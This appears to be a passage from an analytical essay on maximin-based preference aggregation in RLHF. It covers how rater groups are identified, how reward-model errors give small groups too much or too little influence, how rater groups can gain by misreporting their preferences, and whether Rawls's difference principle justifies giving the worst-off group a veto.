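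This evidence favours grouping raters by their choices, but the resulting clusters reflect whatever divides raters most often in the data, which may be as trivial as a taste for short answers. Gopinadh and colleagues' clusters were partly based on answer length. If most prompts are about recipes and emails, people who like short answers may get a veto while members of a religious minority, who differ from others on only a few prompts, get none.

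Individual tastes may also matter less than either approach assumes. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the model tuned to each person scored only about 1.5 points higher than one tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. If people want much the same thing, groups have little to veto. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the responses in PRISM were too similar for standard methods to learn preferences for traditional or secular values. The gain may therefore be small because the participants had to choose between similar responses two years earlier.

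### What choices can reveal about groups

Clustering raters by their choices works only if the choices contain enough information to reveal the groups, and often they don't. If raters pick A over B half the time, they may be split into two camps that permanently disagree, every rater may waver, or nobody may care and people may be guessing because the form requires an answer. Only the first case gives a developer a reason to form two groups.

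Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish groups that disagree from raters who choose inconsistently or have no preference, however many raters take part. In the Pell Grant example, two groups of students disagreed, and 74 per cent of the pooled choices favoured response A. The same figure would arise if every student picked A 74 per cent of the time, or if 48 per cent always preferred A and the other 52 per cent had no preference and tossed a coin.

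A developer can detect lasting disagreement by asking each rater the same question twice. In the original example, two students chosen at random disagree 38.5 per cent of the time, while a student asked twice gives different answers only 18 per cent of the time. If every student picked A 74 per cent of the time, both figures would be 38.5 per cent. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two figures measures exactly how much of the disagreement is lasting. The method assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, but raters who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make the method overstate lasting disagreement.

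Asking raters the same question repeatedly doesn't distinguish indifference from wavering, because both make answers change. Raters also need an option to abstain. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated questions and this option together identify the direction of preference, the amount of lasting disagreement and the share of answers that express no preference. They tested this only on artificial data built to match the theory, and they don't claim that every lasting disagreement deserves protection.

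Hidden indifference matters because maximin can give great power to a group that hardly cares, as it did to the nearly indifferent minority when each group's lowest reward was zero. If raters could abstain, the developer would at least have a sign that such a group might not need protecting.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that if raters belong to at least two types, anonymous choices can't reliably reveal which response has the highest average reward. They also proved that standard estimation methods can't recover how much the types' rewards vary. In the second Pell Grant example, A won 52.2 per cent of the choices although the average reward favoured B by 0.42. If every student had picked A 52.2 per cent of the time, the anonymous data would look the same, but the average reward would favour A by 0.09 and there would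 be no minority to protect.

A developer can estimate how much preferences vary between raters by knowing only that two choices came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct the training of a single policy towards the average reward. Sorting every rater into a group takes much more information, because the pairs can show that people disagree but not who disagrees with whom.

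Shirali and colleagues don't recommend using the extra information for maximin. They proved that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the choices, so maximin fails this test. They accept that a policymaker might have reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight.

### Why three options can reveal what two cannot

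Gölz and colleagues see no hope of clustering raters from pairwise comparisons if each rater makes only one choice. Chidambaram and colleagues show that asking raters a different question can help. Suppose half of the raters give short, medium and long answers rewards of −3, 0 and 3, and the other half give them 3, 0 and −3. The two halves cancel out in every pairwise comparison, so each answer wins 50 per cent of the time, as if all raters were indifferent.

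If each rater picks the best of all three answers, only 4.7 per cent of the picks go to the medium answer and the rest go to the extremes. Indifferent raters would pick the medium answer a third of the time, so a single three-way choice per rater is enough to tell a divided population from an indifferent one.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 economics paper by Fox and colleagues. If enough raters each choose once among three or more responses, their choices determine the whole distribution of preferences. The result requires that rewards be a weighted sum of known features, that those features vary enough between responses, and that the responses a rater sees not depend on the rater's preferences. The last condition could fail if people write their own prompts, since those who care about religion may ask about it more.

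Many pairwise choices per rater can also work, but each rater must make at least as many different comparisons as there are features. A reward model with a thousand features would need at least a thousand different comparisons from each rater, and more in practice because a single choice gives little information about a probability.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the difference on simulated raters with three invented personalities. Two of the personalities were exact opposites, and each was assigned to 30 per cent of the raters. Every rater made one choice. The table shows how often the best resulting model for each personality predicted that personality's preferences.

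| Information used | First opposite (30%) | Second opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One choice between two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One choice among three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| The raters' true personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with the two opposites, as the theory predicts, but the models were still far worse than those trained with the true personalities. The theorem describes what is possible with unlimited data, and results from a real dataset may be much worse.

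If preferences form a continuous spectrum, a developer who knew exactly how many people hold each set of preferences would still have to choose where one group ends and the next begins. A narrow group at the far end would get a lower reward from most policies than a broad group that included more moderate people, so the boundary would affect how much the extreme raters could block.

### Satisfied groups with dissatisfied members

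In the two mixed halves of the running example, the group that contains the minority gets an average reward of 0.9 from A. A developer who looked only at group rewards would see two satisfied groups, even though a tenth of one group's members get nothing.

A reward model fitted to the group's pooled choices would give nearly the same result as averaging the members' true rewards. It would put A about 0.78 above B instead of 0.80, and still 0.30 above C, so its scores would not reveal the dissatisfied tenth either.

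Subgroups defined by several traits at once are especially easy to miss. Homan and colleagues found that ethnicity and gender together affected safety judgements in ways that neither explained alone, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Suppose only young women from one ethnic group have the minority's rewards, and they make up a sixth of that group. If the group is a small part of the population, they would be an even smaller share of all women or of all young people. Grouping raters by ethnicity, gender or age alone would then leave them far below the 40 per cent they need to block A.

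Combining the traits would give people with each combination a group of their own, but the groups quickly become small. Homan and colleagues recorded eight categories of ethnicity, and about 210 of their raters reported one. Dividing these raters by ethnicity, two genders and three age bands gives 48 groups with fewer than five members on average. Homan and colleagues used a statistical model that draws on information from larger groups when making estimates for small ones. This makes the estimates for small groups steadier but pulls them towards the average, which could hide part of the difference that a veto is supposed to protect.

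Simulated raters can hide a dissatisfied subgroup within a larger group. In their experiment with four countries, Chidambaram and colleagues had each simulated rater answer at random, with probabilities taken from national survey results. For example, every simulated Mexican had an 84 per cent chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers and a 13 per cent chance of opposing it. In the real survey, the 13 per cent were particular people, who might well agree with one another on other questions too. The simulation spread their opposition randomly across all the Mexican raters, so it couldn't show whether a policy that satisfied Mexico on average left a lasting group of Mexicans dissatisfied.

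A developer who has several choices from each real rater could look for such people directly. If a group's reward model repeatedly gives low probabilities to what the same few members choose, those members may need a group of their own. If the poorly predicted choices are spread evenly among the members, they are more likely to be noise, and splitting the group would give a veto to people who don't share a preference.

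## How far can a small, extreme or strategic group change what the model does?

The examples so far assumed that the developer knows each group's true rewards. In practice, training relies on reward models, which are most likely to be wrong for small groups that supply few choices. A group's veto therefore depends on its reward model, and the group benefits from the veto only if that model is accurate.

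### Influence without benefit

In the running example, the majority gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6, the minority gives them 0, 1 and 0.6, and maximin always picks C. Suppose the minority's reward model wrongly scores C at 0.1. Maximin then picks A half the time and B half the time. This error in one group's reward model lowers both groups' true average reward from 0.6 to 0.5.

Overestimates cause a different problem. Suppose there is also a response D that is worth nothing to anyone, but the minority's reward model has seen few responses like it and scores it at 2. Maximin now produces A two-thirds of the time and D one-third. According to the reward models, both groups get 0.67, which looks better than the 0.6 from C. The majority does get 0.67, but the minority gets nothing. The minority's reward model has changed a third of the responses, and a developer who checked only the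 estimated rewards would think the minority had gained.

The same error would not change the outcome if rewards were averaged by each group's share. With a weight of 0.05 for the minority, D would score 0.1 and A would score 0.95. Maximin magnifies errors in a small group's reward model just as it magnifies the group's preferences.

These errors shrink slowly as data accumulates. For linear reward models, Mukherjee and colleagues use an error bound that falls with the square root of the number of choices the group supplies. A group that supplies 1 per cent of the choices therefore has a bound about ten times as high as if it had supplied them all.

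### Learning shared tastes from everyone's choices

SharedRep-RLHF, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, tries to reduce this error by having all the groups' reward models share a layer, as described earlier. A fixed language model first turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, 768 of them for GPT-2. In their version of MaxMin-RLHF, each group's reward model multiplies these numbers by its own weights and learns all the weights from that group's choices. SharedRep-RLHF instead writes the reward of group u as

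rᵤ(x, y) = wᵤ₁ · s₁(x, y) + … + wᵤₖ · sₖ(x, y)

Each s is a score for one taste, such as brevity, and each w is how much group u cares about that taste. Everyone's choices help fit the taste scores, but only group u's choices directly inform its weights. In the theory the weights are never negative and sum to one, so with two tastes, only one number has to be estimated from a small group's choices instead of 768.

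The method can help only as far as groups have tastes in common. If they have none, it reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

Mukherjee and colleagues state that with SharedRep-RLHF, the error for every group falls as the total number of choices grows, whichever group they come from. This can't be true of a group that supplies very few. If a group supplied no choices, any weights for that group would fit the data equally well, however many choices the other groups made. Their theorem that SharedRep-RLHF produces better policies builds on this error bound, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem.

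### Film reviews that suited neither group

The main experiment again used GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The majority wanted only brevity, while the minority weighted positive sentiment at 70 per cent and brevity at 30 per cent. Because Mukherjee and colleagues defined both groups' preferences by formula, they could measure how well each policy really served each group. They also trained a maximin policy on the true scores as a benchmark. It scored 0.808 for the minority and 0.848 for the majority.

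| Minority's share | Minority, MaxMin-RLHF | Minority, SharedRep | Majority, MaxMin-RLHF | Majority, SharedRep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |

MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share fell. Surprisingly, the majority scored lower than the minority in every row, so the majority was the worst-off group, and maximin should have been training the model for that group.

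Lack of data can't explain the majority's score of 0.445, because the majority supplied 99 per cent of the choices in that row. More likely, the minority's reward model gave lower scores than the majority's, so training wrongly favoured the minority. A poor estimate or different zero points in the two reward models could cause this. The results for SharedRep-RLHF fit this explanation, because it raised the majority's score to 0.693 with the same data by changing how the two reward models were fitted.

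Here both groups fell short of a benchmark policy that served both well, the majority by 0.40 and the minority by 0.22. The minority's reward model may have had a large effect on the outcome, but the minority didn't get the benefit that a veto normally gives the group that uses it.

SharedRep-RLHF did better for both groups at every share, but Mukherjee and colleagues chose the number of tastes after comparing results for several values, which gives their method a slight advantage. They also counted how often each policy's response beat the benchmark policy's response to the same prompt. By the majority's standard, MaxMin-RLHF won more often than SharedRep-RLHF at three of the four shares, and at the 5 per cent share it won 34 per cent of the time against 15. MaxMin-RLHF's responses must have varied more in length, with some shorter than the benchmark's and others much longer. Mukherjee and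 colleagues suggest that its higher win rates reflect a bias towards the majority, but that is hard to reconcile with its lower average scores by the majority's standard.

### Conflicting tastes in mathematics

Mukherjee and colleagues used a school mathematics task from the GSM8K collection in which the majority prefers brief answers and the minority prefers step-by-step explanations. The benchmark policy scored 0.415 for the minority and 0.784 for the majority.

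| Minority's share | Minority, MaxMin-RLHF | Minority, SharedRep | Majority, MaxMin-RLHF | Majority, SharedRep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.687 | 0.609 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.538 | 0.530 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |

This time the minority was worst off in every row. At a share of 5 per cent, the minority got a third of its benchmark score under MaxMin-RLHF, while the majority got 0.687, its best result in the table. In theory a 5 per cent group has the same veto as any other, but in this run the minority had hardly any protection.

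The scores for MaxMin-RLHF don't follow a smooth trend. The minority did better with 1 per cent of the data than with 5 or 10, and the majority did worst when the minority was smallest. Differences between training runs probably account for much of this. With scores this irregular, a developer can't easily predict whether a very small group will have too little influence or too much.

SharedRep-RLHF was steadier than plain MaxMin-RLHF and served the minority better when the minority's share was 10 per cent or less, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15 and 20 per cent. The minority's score under SharedRep-RLHF fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as its share grew, so something other than a lack of data must limit the method. The shared tastes may be too coarse to describe what the minority wants, even when there is enough data to show it.

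### When the majority is worst off

In a third experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to reply to users. The majority gave harmlessness a weight of 70 per cent and helpfulness 30 per cent, while the minority cared only about helpfulness. With a minority of 1 per cent, MaxMin-RLHF scored −0.119 for the majority and −0.038 for the minority. The benchmark policy scored 0.442 and 0.032, so the majority did much worse under MaxMin-RLHF than it could have, even though it supplied nearly all the data.

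SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score by 0.055, to 0.017, but lowered the majority's by 0.21, to −0.329, even though the majority was already worse off. Mukherjee and colleagues present the minority's gain as a success and point out that the majority's win rate rose from 41 to 43 per cent. By the maximin standard, however, the result was worse, because the lowest group average fell. With a minority of 10 per cent, the two methods gave similar results.

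### What other groups pay

Wang and colleagues compared MaxMin-RLHF with MPO on the same three criteria as in their experiment described earlier, and the results give some idea of how much the others lose under maximin. The baseline was Reward Soups, which trains one model for each criterion and averages the models' parameters equally. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the responses against those of the reference policy. The table gives the percentage of wins, excluding ties, so a figure below 50 means training made the model worse on that criterion.

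| Method | KL penalty β | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.1 | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 |
| Reward Soups | 0.1 | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
| MPO | 0.1 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.5 | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| Reward Soups | 0.5 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 |
| MPO | 0.5 | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 |

MaxMin-RLHF is meant to raise the lowest figure, but its lowest figure was below the equal mixture's with both penalties. With the weaker penalty, the two were nearly the same, at 44.6 and 44.8, and MaxMin-RLHF did no better on any criterion. It was 3.3 points lower on harmlessness and 5.0 lower on humour. With the stronger penalty, it gained 4.8 points on humour, but its lowest figure was 46.1, compared with 50.0 for the equal mixture.

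The maximin goal is probably not to blame, because MPO has the same goal and had the highest minimum with both penalties. The methods also used different information. Wang and colleagues trained MaxMin-RLHF with three ready-made reward models, whose scores they put on a common scale with Z-scores, whereas Reward Soups and MPO combined models that had learned directly from choices. If the ready-made helpfulness model rewarded something other than what GPT-4 rates as helpful, training could raise its score without making the responses more helpful. That would be another case of a reward model influencing training without benefiting the people it represents.

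### Separate answers for each group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid much of the conflict by naming the group in the prompt. The model can then answer the same question differently for Egypt and for Japan, so no group needs to block another's answer. Groups still compete for influence over training, and the maximin objective determines how it is divided.

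Their method trains directly on choices, without separate reward models, and measures each group's loss, which is high when the policy predicts the group's choices badly. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw a choice at random and note which group made it.
2. Raise that group's weight according to the loss on this choice, with a correction for the size of the group.
3. Rescale all the weights to sum to one.
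4. Adjust the policy to fit the choice better, with a larger adjustment if the group's weight is high.

A group that has had high losses for a long time builds up a large weight. But a high loss doesn't always mean the model serves a group badly. With the usual logistic loss, a group that answers by tossing a coin has a loss of at least 0.69 however well the model is trained, while the loss for a group that picks the same response nine times in ten can fall to 0.33. An undecided or careless group can therefore end up with most of the weight even though it has nothing to gain.

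Ramesh and colleagues tested a version with a squared loss on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They trained Gemma-2B to prefer each country's most popular answer to another answer picked at random. Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered the highest loss of any country, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. The second and fifth groups gained weight, and these are Egypt and Japan if the groups are numbered in the order above. Japan supplied the most questions (712), while China supplied the fewest (309) and lost weight. If that numbering is right, the method helped the groups that the model predicted badly, which were not the smallest.

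The test sets were small, with about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan. They also left out the views of everyone who disagreed with their country's most popular answer.

In artificial experiments with two groups and 300 choices, Ramesh and colleagues compared their method with a simpler remedy that weights each choice by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, the simpler remedy worked almost as well. Their method's adaptive weights helped more when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. In one such test, however, the squared-loss version of their method lowered the highest loss but led to worse response choices for the worst-served group than ordinary training did. Ramesh and colleagues concede that their objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a variant that also takes the average into account.

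### How a group can gain by lying

All these experiments assumed that raters answer honestly, but raters who know how a developer will combine their choices may have reasons not to. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a policy they like better by misrepresenting their preferences, whatever the other raters do. They prove that MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof. Their analysis in effect treats each rater as a separate group.

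In the running example, the minority can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose the developer sets each group's lowest reward to zero. If the minority answers honestly, maximin always picks C and the minority gets 0.6. If the minority chooses as though C were worth only 0.41 to it, maximin picks B 16 per cent of the time and C 84 per cent. The minority's true reward then rises to 0.66, and the majority's falls from 0.6 to 0.50. Understating the value of the compromise makes the minority look worse off than it is, so maximin shifts its choices in the minority's favour.

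The lie requires only a small change in behaviour. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, members of the minority would pick C over A 60 per cent of the time instead of 65, and B over C 64 per cent of the time instead of 60. A developer would have trouble distinguishing this from ordinary variation.

A larger lie can backfire. If the minority behaves as though C were worth 0.3, the best policy becomes half A and half B, and the minority gets only 0.5. The same happens if both groups pretend that C is worth 0.41. Each group then gets 0.5 from a coin toss between A and B, although both would have preferred the compromise, C.

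The minority can gain much more by pretending to care less than it does. If it chooses as though all its rewards were half their true size, it gets 0.75. If it chooses almost at random, it looks like the nearly indifferent minority described earlier, and the policy gives B 98 per cent of the time. The minority's true reward is then 0.99 and the majority's is 0.01. Z-scores would remove this incentive, but the minority could still gain by understating the value of C. Minimising the largest regret would reverse the incentive, so the minority would gain by exaggerating its preferences. If it doubled its apparent rewards, it would get 0.71.

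### How many liars does it take?

Grouping raters limits one person's influence. In a group of a thousand, one liar shifts the average reward by about a thousandth of the size of the lie. In a group of ten, a few friends who agree on how to answer can shift it a lot. Small groups are therefore easier to capture, and under maximin a captured small group has as much power as a captured large one.

Liars could also try to get their own group. Suppose that some members of the minority, making up 1 per cent of all raters, falsely claim that C is worth 0.41, and the developer puts them in a separate group. They always appear slightly worse off than the honest members, so maximin responds only to them, and the policy shifts as far as if the whole minority had lied.

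However, clustering would probably not separate the liars from the honest members, because it takes hundreds of choices to tell a rater who picks C over A 60 per cent of the time from one who picks it 65 per cent of the time. The honest members would then dilute the liars' effect. A crude lie, such as claiming that C is worth nothing, would be easier to detect and more likely to put the liars in a separate group. But the policy would then become half A and half B, which gives them 0.5 instead of 0.6. These effects offer some protection against people who exaggerate, but none against people who sincerely reject every compromise.

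### Other rules reward lies too

Pooled training, like maximin, invites strategy. It ranks responses by Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warned that this gives raters a reason to misreport. In the earlier example, B wins with an average of 70 per cent although 60 per cent of raters prefer A. If those raters falsely rank B last, B's average drops to 40 per cent and A wins with 60. A majority can get its favourite this way, but a small group usually can't change much by misreporting.

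Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single liar can, in the worst case, bring the average reward close to zero under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximises the raters' average reward using deliberately cautious estimates. This can happen even when a policy with nearly the highest possible average is available. In their example, one rater strongly disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature of the responses that no rater, including the liar, cares about. Averaging then gives this rater a large influence on the policy.

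They don't prove the same for MaxMin-RLHF. But comparable damage is possible under maximin when each group's lowest reward is set to zero. In the earlier example, a minority that pretended not to care reduced the majority's reward to 0.01. This form of maximin favours people who hide how strongly they feel, while unrestricted averaging favours people who exaggerate it.

### The price of honest answers

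A developer who chooses a rule under which raters never gain by lying may lose much of the attainable average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any such rule achieves at most 1/k of that reward in the worst case, so with ten raters the loss can reach 90 per cent.

Their proof treats training as an election and applies a theorem from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. Under the theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Suppose the rule follows one of k raters. That rater's favourite response could be worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while another response is worth almost 1 to everyone. The average reward is then 1/k when it could have been almost 1. If the rule instead chooses between two fixed responses, both may be worthless.

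Letting one randomly drawn rater decide removes any reason to lie, since a rater's answer matters only if that rater is drawn, but it can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. If each of ten raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and 0 to the others, each gets 0.1 on average, even when a compromise would give all of them 0.99.

These are worst cases, and a strategyproof rule loses much less when raters broadly agree. The theorem is also about average reward, so it doesn't show how much the worst-off group would lose under a strategyproof rule. In both examples, though, the compromise would also have given the worst-off rater far more reward.

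With stronger assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues find a method that makes lying almost pointless. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate how much each rater values each feature of the responses, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' values.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

Exaggeration doesn't help a rater who is already above the median, because the median doesn't move. Some incentive to lie remains because the estimates are imprecise, but the bound on it halves each time the number of choices per rater quadruples. The guarantee also requires that the model can vary each feature independently, which is often unrealistic because more detailed answers are usually longer.

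Small groups can't easily manipulate the median because their values have little effect on it. In the running example, the median values are those of the majority, so the method always picks A, and the minority gets nothing whether it lies or tells the truth. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method approaches the highest possible average reward as raters and choices increase, but this requires the median value to approach the average value. The median doesn't approach the average when a small group cares much more than everyone else. In the second Pell Grant example, the average reward favours the response that explains the grant by 0.42, but the median student prefers the response that leaves it out.

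## Does Rawls's argument support giving rater groups this power?

A developer who gives the worst-off group so much power needs a moral reason for it. Chakraborty and colleagues based MaxMin-RLHF on an egalitarian rule from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice. Other researchers on fairness in machine learning have turned to the philosopher John Rawls, as Lundgard describes in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (2020). Rawls wrote that those who benefit least have a kind of veto, but he meant a veto over the terms of an imagined agreement about a society's institutions. Only parts of his argument carry over to people who rate a chatbot's responses.

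### The difference principle and its veto

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls defends two principles. One guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The other allows social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged. The requirement about the least advantaged is called the difference principle.

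Suppose a country can choose among three tax systems.

| Taxes | Unskilled workers' income | Entrepreneurs' income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Moderate | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Low | 25,000 | 100,000 |

The difference principle favours moderate taxes. It allows entrepreneurs to earn twice as much as workers, because equal incomes would weaken entrepreneurs' incentives and leave workers poorer. It rules out low taxes, which would give entrepreneurs another 40,000 but leave workers 5,000 poorer. Rawls gives basic liberties priority over the difference principle, so a country able to secure them couldn't restrict anyone's freedom of speech to raise workers' income further.

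Rawls derives the principles from an imagined agreement among people choosing their society's rules. They begin with an equal division, because nobody can reasonably expect more than an equal share or has reason to accept less. They would then permit inequalities that made everyone better off. Because they start from equality, Rawls writes, "those who benefit least have, so to speak, a veto". People who gain more must do so on terms they can justify to those who gain least.

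Like the veto under maximin, this one doesn't depend on how many people hold it and belongs only to those who have least. Rawls adds that the better off "should not have a veto" over benefits for the least favoured. In an earlier example, maximin training likewise raised the minority's reward while letting the majority's fall from 0.93 to 0.52.

The differences matter more. If the least advantaged refuse a proposal in Rawls's agreement, everyone keeps an equal share. In maximin training, the nearest thing to a fallback is the reference policy, which may already serve some groups much worse than others. Rawls's veto is also just a step in an argument for a principle, and doesn't let any group stop a particular decision later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls expected legislators to apply the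 difference principle and didn't want it in the constitution. Courts therefore couldn't use it to overrule the legislature, even on behalf of the poorest citizens.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

The people in Rawls's agreement choose from behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know their class, their talents, their aims in life, their attitude to risk or even what kind of society they live in. Rawls points out that nobody can hold out for better terms, because nobody knows which terms would be better for them. Raters do know what they like, and a group of them can gain by understating the value of a compromise, a bargaining tactic the veil is meant to rule out.

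Rawls compares the choice behind the veil to the maximin rule for decisions under uncertainty, which picks the option with the best worst outcome. He argues that the rule makes sense when people can't estimate how likely each outcome is, care little about anything above the minimum they can secure, and would otherwise risk outcomes they could hardly accept, but he doesn't recommend it in general. He also avoids calling the difference principle "the maximin criterion", partly because the name might suggest that his main argument assumes an extreme fear of risk.

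Raters seldom meet these conditions. A developer usually knows how many raters belong to each group, and so can calculate the probability of being in each one. In the running example, the majority prefers A to the compromise, C. Someone with an equal chance of being any rater has a 95 per cent chance of being in the majority. That person expects 0.95 from A and 0.6 from C, and so would choose A, which is also the result of averaging. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar restriction on information in 1953 to defend a utilitarian theory.

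The minimum that maximin guarantees may also be very low, which gives people good reason to want more. Only a few prompts can produce a response that someone could hardly accept. The worst answer to a question about pasta, for example, is usually a bad recipe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls later denied that the maximin rule could justify the difference principle by itself. The difficulty is a rival principle called restricted utility, which guarantees basic liberties, some form of equal opportunity and a decent minimum income, and then maximises average welfare. Its worst outcome is tolerable, so people behind the veil of ignorance have no disaster to guard against. Rawls conceded that such mixed principles are much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism.

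*Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 2,508 participants, of what people choose behind a simple version of the veil. Participants chose whether an AI assistant helping a group with unequally placed members should give priority to the worst-off member or maximise the group's total. Those who didn't know their own position favoured the worst off more often than those who did. They also gave fairness as a reason more often, and were more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views explained the difference well.

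These results show that a veil can make people more willing to help whoever has least, but not that people would accept maximin among raters. Participants in the game all wanted a larger harvest and could count it in the same units, whereas rater groups want different things from the same response. Participants also chose between two principles, so the results don't show how much they would let everyone else lose for a small gain to the worst off.

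### Justifying a policy to each person

In his later work, Rawls put more weight on reciprocity, the idea that people who cooperate should all benefit. He starts from equality and considers gradually lower taxes. At first everyone gains, but after some point the better off can gain only if the worse off lose, and he argues that reciprocity requires people to stop there. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, finds a gap in this argument.

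Otsuka objects that nothing requires them to compare the options in that order. In the table of tax systems, moving directly from high taxes to low ones also benefits everyone, since workers gain 5,000 and entrepreneurs gain 80,000. From there, a move to moderate taxes would cost the entrepreneurs 40,000, so it wouldn't benefit everyone. Mutual benefit can therefore support either system, depending on which one people compare with equality first. The philosopher Robert Nozick had made a related argument in the 1970s that if the less talented may offer to cooperate only on the terms best for them, the more talented could make the same demand.

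Otsuka thinks we can still defend the difference principle with a different idea, that a policy must be justifiable to each person separately. He uses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a family with a healthy child and a disabled child must decide where to live.

| Choice | Healthy child's welfare | Disabled child's welfare | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
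| Suburb | 25 | 6 | 31 |

The suburb has the higher total, but Otsuka argues that the family should choose the city. The healthy child would be better off than the disabled child in either place, so it is hard to justify giving the healthy child more at the disabled child's expense. If there were only one child, with an even chance of being healthy or disabled, the suburb would be the better choice, because its expected welfare is 15.5 and the city's is 15. Reasoning behind the veil treats the two children's lives as possible outcomes for one child, and so ignores that the healthy child's gain does nothing for the disabled child.

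The most promising argument for letting a small group of raters block a response compares people's complaints one pair at a time. In the running example, each minority member would lose 0.6 if the model gave A instead of C, and each majority member would lose 0.4 if it gave C instead of A. If rewards are comparable, a minority member has the stronger complaint, and on this argument it doesn't matter that the majority is nineteen times as large.

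But the argument depends on more than who ends up lowest. Otsuka imagines a society that can build its economy on either computing or industry. With computing and the difference principle, mechanics earn $50,000 and mathematicians earn $75,000. With industry and restricted utility, mechanics earn $100,000 and mathematicians earn $40,000. Each arrangement puts a different group at the bottom, and that group can complain about it. The mechanics would lose more under computing ($50,000) than the mathematicians would under industry ($35,000), but the mathematicians would end up with a lower income and further behind the other group. Otsuka judges that the mathematicians' complaint is stronger overall, which favours the difference principle.

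The same conflict arises in an earlier example. Policy P gives three groups rewards of 10, 6 and 1, and Policy S gives them 4, 5 and 6.

| Policy | Worst-off group | Its reward | Its reward under the other policy | Gap to the best-off group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | Group 3 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| S | Group 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

Group 3's complaint against P is stronger in two respects, because its reward is lower and the gap is larger. Group 1's complaint against S is stronger in a third, because it loses 6 while Group 3 loses only 5. Maximin depends only on the lowest reward under each option, 1 for P and 4 for S, so it would select S however much Group 1 lost.

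Otsuka concludes that the difference principle isn't fundamental, because it follows from comparing people's complaints only if the gains and losses are the right size. If the worst off would lose little under restricted utility and others would gain a great deal, the comparison could favour restricted utility. His argument therefore gives badly served raters a strong claim, but other people's losses can outweigh it.

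He also holds that only individual people can have complaints, because a group has no point of view from which to object. A developer can't tell from a rater group's average reward how strong any one member's complaint is.

### Institutions, incomes and rewards

Rawls applies the difference principle to what he calls the basic structure, meaning the main political, economic and social institutions, which shape people's lives from birth. He contrasts this with dividing a fixed stock of goods among particular people whose desires are known. His theory does not determine, in the abstract, which division of such a stock is more just. He writes that it is natural in such cases to distribute according to desires and needs, or even to maximise total satisfaction, unless one prefers equality.

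Maximin training looks more like dividing a stock among people with known desires, since it takes raters' preferences as given. Rawls criticises the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's earlier attempt to settle fairness this way. In Braithwaite's example, a trumpeter and a pianist disturb each other when they practise at the same time. The trumpeter would rather both played than neither, while the pianist would rather have silence. On Braithwaite's analysis, the trumpeter's tolerance for noise gives him a stronger bargaining position, so he gets 26 evenings and the pianist gets 17. Rawls takes this as a sign that we cannot work out what is fair by calculating a bargain from people's given preferences.

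A widely used language model might still be close to a basic institution. If many people depended on it for schooling, legal help or job applications, its answers could affect their opportunities. In the Pell Grant example, an assistant that stops mentioning a grant costs low-income students money for their education, which is the kind of loss Rawls cared about. A preference for shorter film reviews does not affect anyone's life chances.

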